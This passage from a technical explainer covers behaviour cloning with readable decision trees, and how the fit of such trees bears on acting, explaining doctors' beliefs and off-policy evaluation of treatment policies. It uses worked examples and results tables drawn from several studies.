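Cloning can also avoid the squared growth. Foster and colleagues prove this for cloning with the logarithmic loss when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, one rule covers every step, and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own. A large neural network may come close to meeting that last condition, but a small tree often can't. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs didn't increase the share of reward lost.

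### When the form cannot fit the demonstrator

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that cloning may pick a policy much worse than the best one available when none of the candidates can reproduce the demonstrator, even with unlimited data.

In an invented example, a builder has to choose between two trees for runs of 100 decisions. The demonstrator's action is always predictable, and each tree picks its actions at random according to its own probabilities. Tree A gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 1 for 99% of patients, but only 0.05 at every decision for the other 1%. Tree B gives it 0.992 at every decision for all patients.

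| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement per decision | 99.05% | 99.2% |
| Average logarithmic loss | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| Complete runs matched | 99% | 45% |

Tree B does better on both per-decision scores, although it departs from the demonstrator in more than half of all runs. The logarithmic loss includes a penalty for each of tree A's 100 decisions on every rare patient, even though the run had already failed at the first error.

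Rohatgi and colleagues express the problem as a limit on how far the learned policy can be from the demonstrator:

distance of learned policy ≤ *C* × distance of best candidate + sampling error

The distance is the squared Hellinger distance between the probabilities that two policies assign to complete runs. It is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never produce the same run. In the example it is 0.02 for tree A and 0.66 for tree B. For cloning with the logarithmic loss, *C* grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. It can be infinite if a policy gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, which can easily happen at a leaf with few records.

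When the demonstrator is a neural network, a builder can prevent these infinite penalties by mixing some of the network's own probabilities into the tree's during training. But *C* still grows with the length of the run. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that sums a separate loss for each step, *C* grows this way on some problem. Their proof uses a problem in which the best candidate is almost perfect, with a distance of only 2^(−*H*), so it may have little bearing on a tree with a visible accuracy gap.

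A method that compares complete runs can keep *C* constant regardless of their length. For each recorded run, it computes the ratio of the probabilities that two candidate policies give to the whole sequence of actions, then converts that ratio into a vote between −1 and 1. One very bad run therefore can't outweigh all the others. Tree A gains about 0.2 of a vote on 99% of runs and loses a full vote on the other 1%, so the method chooses tree A. Searching every possible tree this way is impractical, but a builder who has already trained ten trees needs only 45 comparisons to choose among them.

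Even this method treats every departure from the demonstrator as equally bad. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner must make some mistakes if it can't copy the demonstrator everywhere, and that it has to try actions to learn which mistakes harm its performance. A robot might move a peg close to a hole exactly as a person would, then fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch. A different approach to the hole might work better for the robot, even if no person would choose it.

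They replace the requirement that the candidates include the demonstrator's policy with a weaker one. In the situations the demonstrator reaches, the candidates need only allow nearly as much improvement in reward as a free choice of action would. The loss from the poor fit then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. They also recommend practising from situations the learner can reach by itself, because learning to finish a route doesn't help if the learner can't start it. Their experiments limited what simulated robots could do and didn't involve readable policies. But the same reasoning suggests that if a small decision tree steers too coarsely to get through a narrow gap, it should take the longer way round, even though this would lower its agreement with the demonstrator.

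### Disagreements that cost nothing

Many disagreements don't affect the reward. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) provides the best-known evidence. Its method, VIPER, achieved a perfect score at Pong and also produced a decision tree with a single test and two leaves that balanced a pole on a moving cart for the maximum reward of 200.

The 2018 paper doesn't report how often its trees agreed with their teachers, but *MoËT* does for its own VIPER trees. On the pole task, the best tree earned the full score of 200 and chose the same action as its teacher 97% of the time. If disagreements were independent and each one ended the run, such a tree would last all 200 steps in only 0.2% of runs. But a push in the wrong direction tilts the pole only slightly, and the next push can correct it.

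A copy can outperform its teacher. In the spacecraft-landing task in *MoËT*, the teacher scored 191, the best VIPER tree about 215, and the best mixture of trees more than 260. Both copies were the best of many, so luck probably accounts for part of their lead. Still, anyone who judged the copies only by how often they matched the teacher's actions would have counted some of their improvements as errors.

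But average reward can hide rare failures. In a simplified version of Pong, a VIPER tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in testing. A formal check then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree to handle this case and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Reward also measures only what its designer chose to include. Another tree earned the maximum reward for keeping the pole from falling, but it didn't reliably bring the pole back to rest.

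A builder with a simulator can largely ignore the agreement rate and measure reward, including in the worst runs. This isn't possible with only clinical records, where the nearest substitute is for doctors to review a sample of disagreements and judge how much harm each would do and whether a later decision could undo it.

### Different beliefs behind the same actions

A policy can match a demonstrator's actions well and still give the wrong reasons for them, which matters if the purpose is to explain the demonstrator. Hüyük and colleagues could test this because they knew their simulated doctors' beliefs exactly. Each doctor starts with a 50% belief that the patient is ill and repeats a test until confident enough to declare the patient ill or healthy. The test misses 40% of ill patients and wrongly flags 40% of healthy ones. In one version the doctors know these rates, and in the other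 they believe the test misses only 20% of ill patients.

The researchers compared INTERPOLE with a recurrent network and three other methods that estimate beliefs. Belief mismatch and policy mismatch measure how far a model's beliefs and action probabilities are from the doctor's. Both mismatches use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, and the table gives them in thousandths. Stopping error measures how badly a model predicts when the doctor will stop testing. Lower is better on all three measures.

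| Doctors | Method | Belief mismatch | Policy mismatch | Stopping error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Recurrent network | none to compare | 6.7 | 5.91 |
| Accurate | Disease model first, then decision boundaries | 42.7 | 47.9 | 6.34 |
| Accurate | Disease model first, then reward function | 42.7 | 62.1 | 6.41 |
| Accurate | Disease model and reward function together | 26.1 | 2.1 | 5.42 |
| Accurate | INTERPOLE | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.38 |
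| Biased | Recurrent network | none to compare | 191.8 | 2.22 |
| Biased | Disease model first, then decision boundaries | 83.2 | 125.4 | 3.80 |
| Biased | Disease model first, then reward function | 83.2 | 144.0 | 3.46 |
| Biased | Disease model and reward function together | 84.9 | 62.8 | 3.12 |
| Biased | INTERPOLE | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |

With accurate doctors, the methods' stopping errors are too close to tell them apart, but the other methods' belief mismatch is 40 to 70 times INTERPOLE's. With biased doctors, the recurrent network predicts stopping almost as well as INTERPOLE, although its policy mismatch is about 100 times as large.

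The same actions can have different explanations. For example, a biased doctor thinks a negative result is three times as likely for a healthy patient (60%) as for an ill one (20%). Two negatives therefore move the doctor's odds that the patient is healthy from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%. If the doctor then stops testing, the threshold for stopping seems to be about 90%. In a model where the doctor knows the true miss rate of 40%, each negative multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so two give 2.25:1, or 69%. This model also predicts that the doctor stops after two tests, but with a threshold of about 70%.

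A hospital would draw opposite lessons from these explanations. Its doctors may be careful but trust the test too much, in which case they need better information about it, or they may understand the test but be satisfied with too little certainty.

Longer records can sometimes distinguish the two. Suppose three positive and three negative results alternate, and then a fourth negative follows. The biased doctor is now 91% sure the patient is healthy and stops testing, while the model with the true miss rate puts that probability at 60% and predicts another test. Differences like this may explain why that model also had the higher stopping error, 3.80 against 2.14.

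The doctors reasoned exactly as INTERPOLE assumes, and Hüyük and colleagues also gave it some of the true values, including how patients' conditions change and how consistently the doctors act. For the biased doctors, they supplied the starting belief as well, because they had found in training that different combinations of starting belief and test error rates could fit equally well. For example, a doctor who knows the true miss rate but starts out 80% sure the patient is healthy also reaches 90% after two negatives.

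The experiment proves that good action matching is not enough to identify a demonstrator's reasons, since one counterexample is sufficient, even an artificial one. It doesn't show that INTERPOLE would recover the beliefs of real doctors, who may not reason as the model assumes and whose starting beliefs nobody supplies. Researchers could learn more by simulating doctors who break the model's assumptions, or by asking real doctors for their probabilities at a sample of visits and comparing them with the model's.

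A builder who has only the records can fit several readable policies that match the recorded actions about equally well and check whether their explanations agree. If one policy implies a threshold of 90% and another implies 70%, the records aren't enough to tell which is right.

### Estimating how another policy would have done

Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how well a policy that was never used would have done. A common method gives each recorded patient a weight:

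*w* = Π π_new(*a*_*t* | *s*_*t*) / π_doctors(*a*_*t* | *s*_*t*)

Here *s*_*t* is the patient's state at decision *t*, *a*_*t* is the action the doctor took, and Π is the product over all the patient's decisions. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients get more weight if they received treatments that the new policy would choose but doctors seldom choose.

The denominator comes from a learned model of the doctors, so errors in that model directly affect the weights. If doctors choose a treatment half the time in some state and the model estimates 5%, the weight of every patient who received it in that state is ten times too large. When the model is wrong at several decisions, the errors multiply.

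The effective sample size shows how many patients the estimate really depends on:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

If 100 patients all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 100. If the model wrongly gives one of them a weight of 50, the effective sample size falls to 149² / 2,599 = 8.5, and that patient has a third of the total weight in the estimate.

A poor model can also produce a high effective sample size and a wrong estimate. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree contains equal numbers of severe and mild patients, and doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. The leaf gives everyone a 50% probability of treatment. To evaluate the policy "treat everyone", the method gives each treated patient a weight of 2, so the effective sample size is high. But 90% of the treated patients are severe. If 60% of severe patients and 95% of mild ones survive with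 treatment, the estimated survival rate is 63.5%, while the true rate is 77.5%. A more accurate model that separated the two groups would correct this error.

In 2025, Matsson and colleagues measured effective sample sizes for several new policies in arthritis and sepsis. They built some of these policies from their readable trees, which predict treatment changes and new treatments separately, and trained others by reinforcement learning. They didn't test a deliberately poor model of the doctors, so the two examples above are based only on the formulas.

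| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual practice | 779 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment for similar patients | 406 | 64 |
| One of the three most common, in proportion to use | 639 | 629 |
| Whichever of the three most common had the best average outcome | 17 | 7 |
| Four policies from reinforcement learning | 3 to 7 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 1 | 2 |

The difference between sample sizes of 406 and 3 to 7 comes from how closely the policies follow what doctors already do, not from readability. The policies that choose by outcome come from the same readable trees, but their sample sizes are nearly as small as those from reinforcement learning.

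In sepsis, even the most common treatment matches only 64 test patients, less than 3% of the total. Patients typically had six decisions, with 25 possible actions at each. If doctors chose the most common action 55% of the time, only 0.55^6 = 2.8% of patients would receive it throughout. In arthritis, with four decisions, a rate of 85% would leave 0.85^4 = 52%, about the same share as the 406 patients who match there.

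An estimate from a tiny sample means little, as the random policy shows. In the sepsis data, a survivor counts as +100 and a death as −100. Doctors' actual practice scored 71.6, equivalent to 86% survival. Random treatment scored 97.9, equivalent to 99% survival, because the estimate depended on one or two patients who happened to live.

For arthritis, the most-common-treatment policy appeared to reduce disease activity compared with actual practice, and the two ranges were well apart. For sepsis, the policy's estimated score was 74.1, with a range of 67 to 83 that includes the score for actual practice. These estimates assume that the records contain everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

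The formula doesn't require a readable model of the doctors, although a readable one makes it easier to notice a missing variable. A builder can calculate the weights with both the tree's probabilities and those of the best black box. If the estimated outcome hardly changes, the accuracy gap probably doesn't matter for this purpose. If it changes a lot, the black box's probabilities are usually the safer choice, provided they are well calibrated.

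### The gap each use can bear

The limits below are judgements based on this evidence, since no study has established a general threshold.

| Use | Score to watch | Tolerable gap | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, with a simulator | Reward from running the readable policy, including its worst runs | Any gap in agreement, if the reward holds up | Many disagreements cost nothing, and running the policy reveals most of those that do |
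| Acting, without a simulator | Complete runs matched, and experts' judgement of each kind of disagreement | A few points where later decisions can correct a mistake, and almost none where they can't | One irreversible mistake can forfeit everything that follows |
| Explaining the demonstrator | Gap to a strong black box, then agreement among explanations that match equally well | Small, though even a gap of zero isn't enough | A large gap means the explanation leaves out something predictable, but different beliefs can produce the same actions |
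| Evaluating another policy from records | Logarithmic loss, calibration and effective sample size | Whatever leaves the estimate nearly unchanged when a black box supplies the probabilities | Errors in the probabilities multiply across decisions, and a large sample size can hide bias |
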